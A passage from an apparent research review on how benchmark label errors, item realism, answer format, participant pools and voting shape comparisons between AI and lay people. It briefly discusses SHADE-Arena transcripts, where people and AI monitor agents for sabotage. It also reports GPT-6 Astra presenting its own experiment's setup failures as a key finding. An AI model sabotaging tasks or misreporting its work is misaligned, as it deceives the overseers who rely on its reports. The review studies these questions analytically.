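The same formula can be solved in reverse to estimate how much of a published opportunity is false. Xu and colleagues measured an opportunity of 8.9% and a risk of 27.9%. If all their items had had two options and 10% of the labels had been wrong at random, about a third of that opportunity would be false. Shi and colleagues measured an opportunity of 12.7% and a risk of 15.5% with Sonnet, and under the same assumptions about an eighth of that opportunity would be false.

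These illustrative figures are probably too pessimistic, because many of the items in both sets have more than two options. When there are four, a wrong label on an item that only the AI got right adds to the false opportunity only if it matches the committee's wrong answer. If all wrong answers are equally likely, this happens one time in three, so these items would add 0.9 points of false opportunity instead of 2.7. Items on which both sides gave different wrong answers would add a little more. When people write their answers freely, a wrong label usually means that nobody gets the point.

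### Labels that share the mistakes of lay people

Label errors are often not random. If the people who wrote the labels often make the same mistakes as the participants, the wrong labels will fall mostly on items that the participants get wrong. In the extreme case, all the wrong labels fall on items that only the AI got right. With the figures from the example, the apparent opportunity would then be 13%, and 10 of those 13 points would be false. If the labels share the AI's mistakes instead, they hide real opportunities, because people who were right are marked wrong.

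This difference matters for the result of Jain and colleagues, whose items did have two options. Their hybrid beat the AI because the human vote got about 30 more sentences right than the AI did among the 280 where the AI had low confidence. Random label errors would not tend to produce such a lead. They shrink the measured difference by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so the true lead would have been larger. But wrong labels that repeat lay people's mistakes could produce it. Each one takes a point from the AI and gives one to the humans, so 15 of them among the 280 sentences would account for the whole lead.

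There is no direct evidence that this happened. But the trained fact-checkers and the participants were all people judging the same sentences, so a misleading web page could have fooled both groups. The sentences on which the AI had low confidence are also likely to be the hardest to label. An independent check of the labels on those 280 sentences would resolve the question and take little work.

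### What recent audits found

Several audits from 2026 found error rates high enough to matter in this calculation. For the most thorough, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physics faculty and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. One benchmark was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which has 202 questions that need no images. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong on every attempt at 98 of them. The physicists attributed only 8 of these failures to the model. In 4 cases the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in the other 86 the question or its gold label was defective.

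Some of the defects were wrong answers in the key, and others were missing information. A question from CritPt, another of the six benchmarks, asked for the energy of a quantum system without saying which of two conventions to use, and their answers differ by a factor of four. An expert can't confirm the label of a question like this, because it has no single correct answer.

When the team removed the 86 defective questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Shi and colleagues require that a model score below 70%, so the set would have met their requirement with the original labels but failed it without the defective questions. Anyone who picks datasets on which AI does badly therefore risks picking some that have bad labels rather than hard questions.

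When models disagree with an answer key, the key can still be right. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an audit of cybersecurity benchmark questions on which at least half of the models had chosen the same "wrong" answer. The label was wrong in 23.8% of the cases checked and right in 65.4%, and most of the rest remained uncertain. Both this audit and the physics audit started from questions that models had missed, so neither the 23.8% nor the physics figure is an error rate for a whole benchmark.

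*SALUS* (2026) estimates an error rate of 37% across all 1,534 public development questions of BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. By its worst-case calculation, one system would have to lead another by about 5 points for us to be confident that it was better. Jain and colleagues found a gain of 1.6 points from hybridisation, and Xu and colleagues found a gain of 0.4 points. These gains are not quite comparable with the 5-point threshold, because a hybrid gives the same answer as the AI on most items, so label errors on those items affect both scores equally.

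When labels record preferences, it can be hard to agree on which ones are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about which of two AI replies is better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 191 labels in the test portion as wrong, but two other AI models both agreed on only 38 of them. Three smaller models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all items, and on 73% to 83% of the items with a confirmed error. As in the two-option calculation, wrong labels penalise models for choosing the better reply, although here other AI models decided which reply was better.

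### How accurate the labels need to be

Shi and colleagues required 90% label accuracy, which seems adequate for their own suite. It would permit up to 395 wrong labels among the 3,957 items, but random errors would mostly fall on items that people and Sonnet both got right or both got wrong. Even if every item had two options, only about 60 of the roughly 500 items on which people were scored right and Sonnet wrong would be false opportunities.

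The same threshold would be too lenient for a set of questions on which the AI is far ahead. With Ω = 3% and R = 27%, keeping the false share of the apparent opportunity below a tenth requires labels that are almost 99% correct. Few of the audited benchmarks come close to that accuracy.

A team can fix most of the problem without rechecking every label. In a set of 1,000 items with these values and 10% wrong labels, people would appear to be right and the AI wrong on 54. An expert who reviewed just those 54 would find the 27 mislabelled ones. The review would miss only about three real opportunities that wrong labels had made look like risks.

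It does require an expert who can answer the questions, and for the hardest items none may be available. Ansari and colleagues could review only 56 of the 70 CritPt problems because they lacked specialists in the remaining subfields. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* cites two analyses from 2026 for the claim that answer keys for hard questions become unaffordable or impossible to write once models surpass the knowledge of the people writing the keys.

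## Realistic questions and what they stand for

Exams supply cheap and fairly reliable answer keys, but exam questions are not what most people bring to an AI. Researchers therefore also look for realistic items, so that their results will apply to something outside the study. An item or a set of items can be realistic in at least three ways:

- *Task realism*: people really do the task, at work or in daily life.
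- *Sampling realism*: each kind of item makes up roughly the same share of the set as it does of real use.
- *Interaction realism*: participants work with the AI as they would if nobody were studying them.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, use a similar division into content, task and context. They find that benchmark builders have given the least attention to context, which includes the software people use to reach a model.

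The warfarin question has task realism, because patients and pharmacists need to know whether two drugs interact. But a bank of practice questions follows a syllabus, not the mix of questions that patients ask. A patient also wouldn't type a question with three answers to choose from. They might ask whether it is safe to take an antibiotic for an infected tooth, and forget to mention that they take warfarin.

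### Exam questions, AI-written sentences and agent transcripts

| | Exam questions | Sentences from Jain and colleagues | SHADE-Arena transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Students answer them, but few other people do | Raters check AI-written text for developers, and careful readers check it for themselves | Developers need to watch AI agents for sabotage, but lay people rarely do this |
| Sampling | Follows a syllabus | Follows a realistic distribution of Gemini's replies to users, with some sentences removed | About two thirds show completed sabotage |
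| Interaction | The AI gets the full question and any answer options | Participants can search the web, but judge one sentence at a time | Participants read a finished transcript and cannot question or stop the agent |

The 1,918 sentences are the most realistic of the three overall. Jain and colleagues contrast them with the tasks in much of the earlier research on complementarity, such as predicting people's incomes or classifying images. The scoring was less realistic. Participants could choose among five ratings, including "Unsupported" and "Disputed", but the team counted every rating except "Accurate" as "Inaccurate". It also marked "Can't confidently assess" as wrong every time, although admitting uncertainty is sometimes a fact-checker's best option.

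The transcripts have task realism but very little sampling realism, since real agents presumably sabotage far fewer than two thirds of their tasks. This can change which side appears to be better. Suppose that a committee of lay people flags 60% of sabotaged transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones, while an AI flags 80% and 10%. Their accuracy then depends on how common sabotage is:

| Share of transcripts with sabotage | Committee, % correct | AI, % correct | AI advantage, points |
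|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 73 | 83 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 94 | 89 | −5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 90 | −8 |

Neither side's ability changes between the rows. The AI catches more sabotage, and the committee raises fewer false alarms. False alarms affect the total more when most transcripts are innocent. Researchers have a good reason to include so much sabotage, because at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a set of 106 transcripts would probably contain none. But they can avoid most of the problem by reporting accuracy separately for sabotaged and innocent transcripts.

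### What preparation removes

Even questions from a realistic source lose some realism when researchers adapt them for a survey. Xu and colleagues filtered out items with complicated tables or heavy formatting, which are common in office work. They presented the remaining items as multiple-choice or short-answer questions. Five of their nine sources are entirely multiple choice, two use only written answers, and two have both.

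Short answers are easier to show and score, and the methods for combining answers depend on them. Xu and colleagues grouped the AI's 20 responses to a written question by meaning and took the largest group as its answer. A committee answer likewise requires at least some participants to agree. If the task were to write a letter to a worried patient, no two people would write the same letter, so there would be no most common answer.

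The answer format can also change how well a model appears to do. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The chatbot had to answer with a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tried different formats on other models. One experiment used an asthma attack that needed emergency care. When GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to pick a letter, they were right 4, 6 and 0 times out of 25. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

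That might suggest that realistic formats simply bring out a model's real ability, but a larger experiment had mixed results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the 60 basic cases from the original study in four formats:

| How the case was written | Form of the answer | Within the accepted range, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions | Letter | 81.8 |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 80.6 |
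| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7 |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter | 84.4 |

The most realistic combination, a patient's message with a free-text answer, had the lowest score, 5.7 points below the same messages with a letter answer, which had the highest. This difference is much larger than the gains of 0.4 and 1.6 points that the two hybridisation studies found. No patients took part. An AI wrote the messages, and a doctor checked that they kept the facts and urgency of the original cases.

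### Why realistic work is hard to score

Part of that difference came from the grading, in which two AI judges had to turn each free-text answer into a letter. On the four cases that were clearly emergencies, the judges' letters marked half of the free-text answers as not urgent enough. All of these answers had recommended same-day care, which falls between the options "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now", and the judges had chosen the former. Many free-text answers also depended on something the patient was to check or report, as a doctor's advice by telephone might, and a single letter cannot include such conditions.

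Expert grading did not settle the matter either. A doctor reviewed 24 answers, a sample chosen to include many difficult ones, and the two AI judges agreed on only 13. Fraile Navarro and colleagues then asked the doctor to re-examine 15 disputed answers and say what advice would have been appropriate. The doctor's choice was within the answer key's accepted range for only 6.

Realism and verifiability conflict because realistic work often has several acceptable results, and people have to judge how good each one is. To get a single correct answer, researchers usually have to narrow the task. Jain and colleagues had participants judge single sentences instead of whole replies because good labels were easier to collect for sentences. But a reply can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is accurate, and labels on single sentences would not show this.

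Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, took the opposite approach and tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against rubrics listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch regards that as failure, because a manager would reject or revise such work.

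Grading takes expertise, as one mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows. It ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader has to understand the experiment well enough to trace that finding back to the faulty setting.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Leading on conventional benchmarks therefore did not mean a model could do Epoch's work well enough.

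In the October test, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones, so a question set that accepts only verifiable answers probably makes AI look closer to replacing experts than it is. It is less clear whether such a set also exaggerates AI's lead over lay people, because Epoch compared the models with its own employees, and lay people might find open-ended research even harder than the models do.

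Epoch's tasks don't fully represent its work either. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Xu and colleagues likewise excluded SimpleQA to leave room for improvement. Such exclusions make sense if the aim is to find what AI still can't do, but they reduce sampling realism, because the remaining tasks are harder for AI than the job as a whole.

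The time required is another obstacle. Epoch had 11 tasks, far fewer than the 1,500 items that Xu and colleagues estimated they would need. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes a larger test by OpenAI, in which experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks that would take a person four to seven hours. Other experts did the tasks, and a third group graded the results without knowing which came from AI. At that length, a single human answer to each of 1,500 tasks would take 6,000 to 10,500 hours, or roughly three to five years of full-time work, before any grading. Rubric scores carry more information than right-or-wrong marks, so fewer tasks might be enough, but a committee of three would triple the hours.

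Researchers can avoid answer keys by asking people to rate the results, but then they have to decide whose ratings to use. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 US adults held 866 conversations in the Google Health app. The study randomly assigned participants to either an AI agent designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment or a plain chatbot built on the same model. Participants preferred the agent, and so did clinicians who did not know which system they were rating. But the two groups' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a high rating from clinicians did not reliably mean that the participant found the conversation useful. Tan and colleagues conclude that the ratings capture different aspects of quality, though noise in either set could also weaken the correlation.

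### Whether AI scores predict results with users

Studies of human-AI teamwork usually measure the AI's ability by giving it each question in full. In ordinary use, a person decides what to tell the AI and what to make of its reply. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested how much difference this makes by using the same questions both ways.

The researchers took 396 questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark that Bowman and colleagues had used: 228 on mathematics, 84 on physics and 84 on moral judgements. They kept only questions that had passed both an earlier error check and their own. In the main study, 650 Prolific participants each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Participants had to send at least one message per question but could otherwise use the chatbot however they liked, and they earned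 ten cents for each correct answer. Half of the participants, chosen at random, tried each of the nine questions alone before using the chatbot.

Chang and colleagues also asked each model every question 50 times without a user. When the models could answer only with a letter, as on many leaderboards, their accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points from that of people using the same model. When they could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points. The team had included mathematics partly because GPT-4o got only about half of the high-school and college questions right on a leaderboard that required letters. It did well on them when it could answer freely, so much of their apparent difficulty came from the format.

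The benchmark also exaggerated the difference between the two models. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when both answered freely without a user. People using GPT-4o led those using Llama by 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and by 5 points if they tried the question first.

Scores for individual questions were not much more informative. The correlation between a model's accuracy on its own and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues would have expected about 0.9 if adding a user had made no difference, even allowing for the small number of users per question. With GPT-4o, users did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With Llama, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%, probably because Llama, the weaker model, made more mistakes for them to correct.

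Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. In most of them, the user had not ignored a correct answer, because GPT-4o gave one in only 36%. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. Users had often asked a related but different question, or left out information needed to solve the problem, like the patient who forgets to mention warfarin.

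The study is only partly realistic. Participants worked through 13 assigned questions in a row, including one attention check, and people with a problem of their own might describe it more carefully. The test questions also came from exams. Chang and colleagues limited the number of college mathematics questions, because in pilot studies most participants found them too hard and accepted the chatbot's first answer. The same could happen with other questions on which the AI is far ahead. If participants copy the AI, the score with users mostly measures the AI's performance alone.

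Both models date from 2024. Current models are far more capable and may be better at noticing that a question is incomplete, but they still can't solve a problem if the user leaves out a number it depends on. It is therefore uncertain how much of the gap remains with 2026 models.

Wang and colleagues tested 2026 models, but they examined only the software between user and model. Researchers usually reach a model through an API, an interface for programs, while most people use a website or an app. Between March and May 2026, the team sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both, five times each. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The companies don't disclose exactly which model answers on their websites, so some of the gap could come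 from different versions. The team also switched off web search and memory where it could, although ordinary users often have them on. No users took part, so any effect of vague or incomplete questions would add to this gap.

How much this matters depends on how a study combines people and AI. In hybridisation, the AI gets the full question, so the score it gets working alone is the right one to use. The same is largely true of one kind of assistance that Xu and colleagues tested, in which GPT-5-mini read the full question and participants saw its two most likely answers with explanations, so nobody had to describe the problem to the AI. This resembles a monitoring job in which software passes each case to the AI and then to a person. A patient asking a chatbot about an antibiotic does have to describe the problem, so the AI advantage on a set of pharmacists' questions may be a poor guide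 to how good the advice will be.

<!-- Editor's note, not for print: Bean et al. is left out. The researcher's note says to drop the only excerpt on it if "the refusal" covers the study itself, and I could not tell whether it does. If it does not, the study belongs in the last subsection, after ChatBench. -->

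## Who counts as a lay person, and which AI they are compared with

An AI advantage is the difference between two scores, so it depends on the people and the AI being compared as well as on the questions. On FACTS Search, Gemini 3 Flash scored 9 points higher than the committees in the study by Shi and colleagues and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1 point higher, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 72 points lower. On CulturalBench, whether the AI leads depends on which of the two larger models is used, because Sonnet scored 2 points higher than the committees and Gemini scored 4 points lower.

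Changing the people has the same kind of effect. A lay person has to look up the answer to the warfarin question or guess, whereas a pharmacist probably knows it. The claim that AI answers an item better than lay people therefore holds only for a particular group of people, model and set of working conditions.

### The people behind the human score

The three main studies all recruited through Prolific, but on different terms:

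| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Filtered for general competence | "Fact Checkers" with experience of testing AI | People with experience of AI tasks |
| Unassisted participants | 475 | 420 | 11 to 91 per dataset |
| Pay | By the hour | £15 an hour | $15 for a session of about an hour |
| Average time per item | 2.4 minutes | 3 minutes | Varied by dataset |
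| Outside help | Online research | Internet and AI tools, but not AI alone | Banned on SafeAgentBench, mostly unspecified elsewhere |
| Answers per item | 5.5 on average | 3 | At least 3 |

None of these groups is a random sample of the public. Xu and colleagues recruited participants from a pool that Prolific had already qualified for evaluating AI models, and excluded four people who failed attention checks. These participants are lay people on quantum mechanics, but closer to professionals at judging whether a fact is right or an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously. Ordinary adults would probably have scored lower, widening the AI's lead.

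The AI's advantage also depends on how much practice the lay people have had. Jain and colleagues tested the same pool again after its members had gained experience of fact-checking. The AI and the sentences were unchanged, but unassisted individuals now averaged 82.7%, up from 75.1%, which cut the AI's advantage from 12.6 points to 5. Some of the gain could have come from weaker participants dropping out.

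Only 11 people supplied the unassisted answers that Shi and colleagues analysed for SafeAgentBench. The dataset has 640 tasks with three answers each, so they must have averaged about 175 tasks apiece. The committees' 85% on that dataset therefore comes from a few people with a lot of practice, and a different 11 might have had a very different score. On SHADE-Arena, 68 people shared 106 transcripts and saw fewer than five each.

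Time limits alone can give the AI an advantage. Xu and colleagues put a red border around the answer box after ten minutes, and gave participants an hour for up to 17 questions. That is ample time for a logic puzzle but not much for QuALITY, whose stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The committees got 61.1% of the QuALITY questions right and the AI got 80.6%. Bowman and colleagues cited an estimate of 93.5% for readers without a time limit. Xu and colleagues used only the difficult questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but people with enough time might well have beaten the AI.

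Extra pay had a less obvious effect. Jain and colleagues offered some unassisted participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, average accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sentences in that group that the AI got wrong, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was only just statistically significant. These are the sentences on which people can correct the AI, so motivation may affect how many of its errors they could correct even when it barely changes their average accuracy.

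### When "unassisted" participants use AI

Xu and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, which makes consulting a chatbot slower but does not prevent it. They also allowed AI tools, so their "unassisted" participants could use a search engine and a chatbot. This may well be how people work in practice, but it blurs the comparison between people and AI.

Suppose that participants copy a share s of their answers, at random, from the same model that the study is testing. A copied answer is right whenever the AI is right and wrong whenever the AI is wrong, so it adds nothing to the opportunity (items that only the human gets right) or the risk (items that only the AI gets right). When people are scored individually, both shrink by the same factor:

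measured Ω = (1 − s)Ω and measured R = (1 − s)R

The AI advantage is R − Ω, so it also shrinks by that factor. If the true opportunity is 10% and the true risk is 35%, copying a fifth of the answers reduces them to 8% and 28%, and the AI's lead falls from 25 points to 20. Copying therefore makes people look more capable than they are and less useful as a check on the AI.

A person who copies the AI can do more damage in a committee. Suppose the AI gets a two-option question wrong, and each person working alone has a 60% chance of getting it right. A committee of three such people, deciding by majority vote, is right 65% of the time. If one of them copies the AI, the committee is right only when both of the others are, which happens 36% of the time.

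Participants may also consult a different model from the one in the study, GPT-5-mini. A stronger model will sometimes be right where GPT-5-mini is wrong, and researchers will then credit participants with another AI's corrections. But the errors of two models tend to overlap. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and those of the human committees. So copying from almost any capable chatbot would tend to make human errors look more like AI errors.

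*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment on labelling text. It compared the labels that GPT-4 and Llama gave to 200 quotations with labels from people, using F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against labels from people who had worked without AI. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The models scored significantly higher against labels from people who had reviewed AI suggestions.

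### How many online participants use AI

The best direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with records of the studies they had taken part in. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1.0% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and the rate did not detectably rise over that time. About 68% of the workers had used it for a study at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

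The 1.0% could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because all 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, or too low, because 76.5% also regularly used other AI services, whose records Sehgal and colleagues did not collect. In a separate survey of 2,500 workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had used AI to help with a study. Others reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, which hid their answer about AI. This method gave an estimate of 14%.

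AI use is probably above the average rate in hour-long tests of knowledge and reasoning. Sehgal and colleagues found that it was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and that about half of the affected submissions involved tasks such as factual recall, reading comprehension or reasoning. But 40% of affected submissions contained only one exchange with ChatGPT, so AI probably produced a smaller share of individual answers than the share of submissions it affected.

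Estimates from single studies tend to be higher. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports on 928 Prolific participants whose keystrokes researchers recorded in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that suggested AI or other outside help, for example because they had pressed too few keys to have typed it. They outscored the other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations, as one would expect if AI use narrows the gap. If 9% of answers came from AI at random, about a quarter of three-person committees would include at least one such answer, compared with 3% of committees if the rate were 1%.

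How many participants use AI to write their answers depends heavily on the website used to recruit them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. (This is a different Xu.) Under 10% of the Prolific participants and over 80% of those on Mechanical Turk appeared to have written at least one answer with AI. Fully automated respondents seem to be much rarer. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a 2026 study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Outside researchers cannot check this result because Prolific, which funded the study, has not released its detection tool to them.

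Telling people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants to avoid it and found no AI use among them, though with groups this small the improvement amounts to a few people. Participants risk little by ignoring such a request. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that explicitly banned AI and had reached a decision on payment, and the researchers running those studies had paid for all 60.

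Chatbot use is especially hard to detect on multiple-choice questions, because a participant can ask a chatbot and click an option without typing anything into the survey. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions, but about half of the affected submissions in the ChatGPT histories included answers in a restricted format, such as a choice, a rating or a number.

The scores from Xu and colleagues at least show that participants did not copy most of their answers from a model as accurate as GPT-5-mini. On BIG-Bench, individuals averaged 24.0% and GPT-5-mini scored 61.6%. If participants had copied from such a model and got every other question wrong, they would have copied only 39% of their answers. The real share must be well below that, since people presumably answered some questions correctly by themselves.

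### One person or a committee

Committees outscored individuals in both hybridisation studies, by 49.9% to 43.5% in that of Xu and colleagues and by 80.6% to 75.1% in that of Jain and colleagues, so the choice between them changes the AI's lead by about 6 points. Voting helps when people are more likely to agree on the right answer than on a wrong one, and hurts when the reverse is true. The table shows how often a committee would be right on an item with two options if its members answered independently:

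| Chance that one person is right | Committee of 3, % correct | Committee of 7, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 26 | 17 |
| 1 in 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 in 3 | 74 | 83 |
| 9 in 10 | 97 | Over 99 |

If every participant in Jain and colleagues' study had been 75% likely to be right on each sentence, a committee of five would have scored about 90%. The actual score was much lower, at 80.6%, because the sentences differed in difficulty. On some sentences most readers were wrong, and extra votes do not help with those.

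The benefit of voting also varied by task. In Xu and colleagues' data, it added 11 points on FACTS Search and 10 on QuALITY. It added nothing on Web of Lies and subtracted 2 points on SHADE-Arena, where individuals answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 43.8% of the time. When a question has many possible answers, as in FACTS Search, people who get it wrong tend to give different answers, so the correct one can get the most votes even if most people miss it.

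Larger committees usually score higher, so committees of different sizes are not comparable. Xu and colleagues collected up to five answers for some items, so they used at most three for each. Shi and colleagues had collected some ratings before they built their rating platform. These ratings did not record whether the participant had received assistance, and the software counted them all as unassisted. As a result, unassisted committees on FACTS Search had an average of 7.26 answers per question, compared with about 3.15 for assisted ones. The unassisted committees looked better only because they had more voters, which reversed the apparent effect of assistance. The team removed the old ratings from all eight datasets.

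The formatting error on CulturalBench discarded 25.8% of unassisted ratings, compared with only 0.08% for one of the assisted interfaces, and it also left some committees with fewer than three answers. If the losses fell at random, only about two items in five would have kept all three unassisted answers, and many of the rest would have had two, which can tie. Accepting more formats recovered 1,376 of 11,043 ratings and restored three ratings per item in every group. A further 286 participants' responses listed only the true options, and the team assumed that they meant the others were false.

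Both faults changed the human score without any participant giving a different answer. An average over all the ratings would not have revealed them. Shi and colleagues recommend checking, for each condition, how many ratings each item has and whether the software read them correctly.

Whether individual or committee scores are more relevant depends on the purpose. Individual scores fit the case of a patient who asks one relative about an antibiotic, while committee scores can matter to a company that pays people to check AI output, since it can hire three people for each item at three times the cost.

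### The AI behind the AI score

The AI score also usually comes from a vote, such as a vote among GPT-5-mini's 20 responses to each question. Jain and colleagues asked their fact-checker 50 times, discarded responses that failed a format check, and took a vote among the remaining 33 or so. Comparing that result with one person's answer gives only the AI the benefit of voting, so it is fairer to use committee scores.

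Even then, the two kinds of vote differ, because twenty responses from one model are more like one person answering the same question twenty times than like answers from twenty people. Voting removes mistakes that the model makes only some of the time, but if the model has a fixed misconception about warfarin, the wrong answer will win every vote.

Access to search may matter more than how often the model answers. Xu and colleagues wanted a dataset that depended on search because their participants could use any tools, and a model limited to its training would have been at an obvious disadvantage. Shi and colleagues let Sonnet and Gemini search when measuring their scores on FACTS Search and CulturalBench, but not when the models assisted participants. On those questions, participants therefore consulted a weaker AI than the one used in the comparison.

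Xu and colleagues describe GPT-5-mini as a frontier model, though it is a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5. They tested no other model, so the 19-point lead they report applies to GPT-5-mini in particular. They acknowledge that other models may make different mistakes and be better or worse at judging their own confidence. The fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built is more specialised. They trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on demonstrations by people who followed a fixed procedure for checking a sentence, so its 87.7% doesn't show what an ordinary chatbot would have scored.

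Companies train models on text from the internet, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. Xu and colleagues mention this as a limitation because they relied heavily on public datasets. If GPT-5-mini had seen some of the items, its score would partly measure memory, and its lead would be smaller on new questions of the same kind.

The transcripts for the three deception sources were private, so GPT-5-mini is less likely to have seen them. It led the committees by 8 points on those sources and by 22 on the five public ones. We would expect this pattern if the model had already seen the public questions, but the evidence is weak because spotting deception is a very different task from answering science questions. A better test would compare public questions with newly written ones on the same subjects. Participants with a browser might also find a published answer key, in which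 case exposure would raise both their scores and the model's.

### When experts replace lay people

An AI that outperforms lay people can still do worse than experts. In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the model's best score on MMLU was 8 points above the average lay participant's and 24 points below the estimated expert score. Xu and colleagues expect that comparing AI with experts instead would change the results most on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which require specialised knowledge.

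With experts in place of lay people, the items on which people can correct the AI would change along with the average. A lay person who overrules the model on a question about warfarin is probably making a mistake, but a pharmacist who does so may have noticed something the model missed. Experts would probably have more chances to correct the AI and less risk of wrongly overruling it. A rule for choosing between human and AI answers would therefore have to be reset, because one tuned to lay people would send experts too few questions.

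Hiring experts for a mixed set of questions is difficult because nobody is an expert in every subject. A pharmacist is a lay person on quantum mechanics, so each subject would need its own group of experts. For some tasks, such as logic puzzles or questions about a short story, it isn't clear who the experts would be. Another problem is that the gold labels often come from experts too, who may make the same mistakes as the expert participants.

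Experts can also defeat the purpose of a sandwiching study, because a pharmacist who already knows the answer can't stand in for a supervisor who knows less than the AI. Experts are more informative for deciding whether people and AI should work together today in a job that experts do.

Even experts may not give answers that reflect their expertise. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) gives the example of a 2023 study that compared physicians' replies on Reddit with replies from an early version of ChatGPT. Independent raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's replies good or very good, but only 22% of the physicians'. Collins found that the physicians' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. One physician responded to a person who feared having cancer only by asking why they thought so. The study measured what physicians write to strangers on Reddit, which is probably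 much less thorough than what they would tell their own patients.

### What studies should report about the comparison

*STREAM* is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, and its rules would suit other subjects as well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers who compare a model with people to state:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them
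- how well they performed, and why the summary measure differs from the one used for the AI, if it does
- what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's

Developers who have no human comparison should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

*HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images. Only 49 compared the models with people, and only one of those stated a time limit for the human participants. Without knowing the time limit, a reader can't tell whether people scored low because the questions were hard or because they were rushed.

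A team could also make an AI look good through its choice of people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators, which compares how well the model and each annotator agree with the remaining annotators. In simulations, a model could pass because the people were poor at the task and often disagreed. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report how much their annotators agreed, describe who they were and publish their individual answers.

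Shi and colleagues do not publish the individual ratings, to keep participants anonymous. They lack complete counts of how many people they recruited or rejected and how many withdrew. They also don't know who searched the web, so the committees may or may not have used a search engine to score 80% on FACTS Search, though that score would be hard to reach without one.

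## How the AI's lead limits what a combination can gain

For a given group of people, model and set of working conditions, each item has a result for the people and a result for the AI, either right or wrong. A combination of the two can beat the AI only on items that the AI got wrong. How many of those items the people got right depends partly on the size of the AI's lead.

### Four possible outcomes

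Every item belongs in one of four cells:

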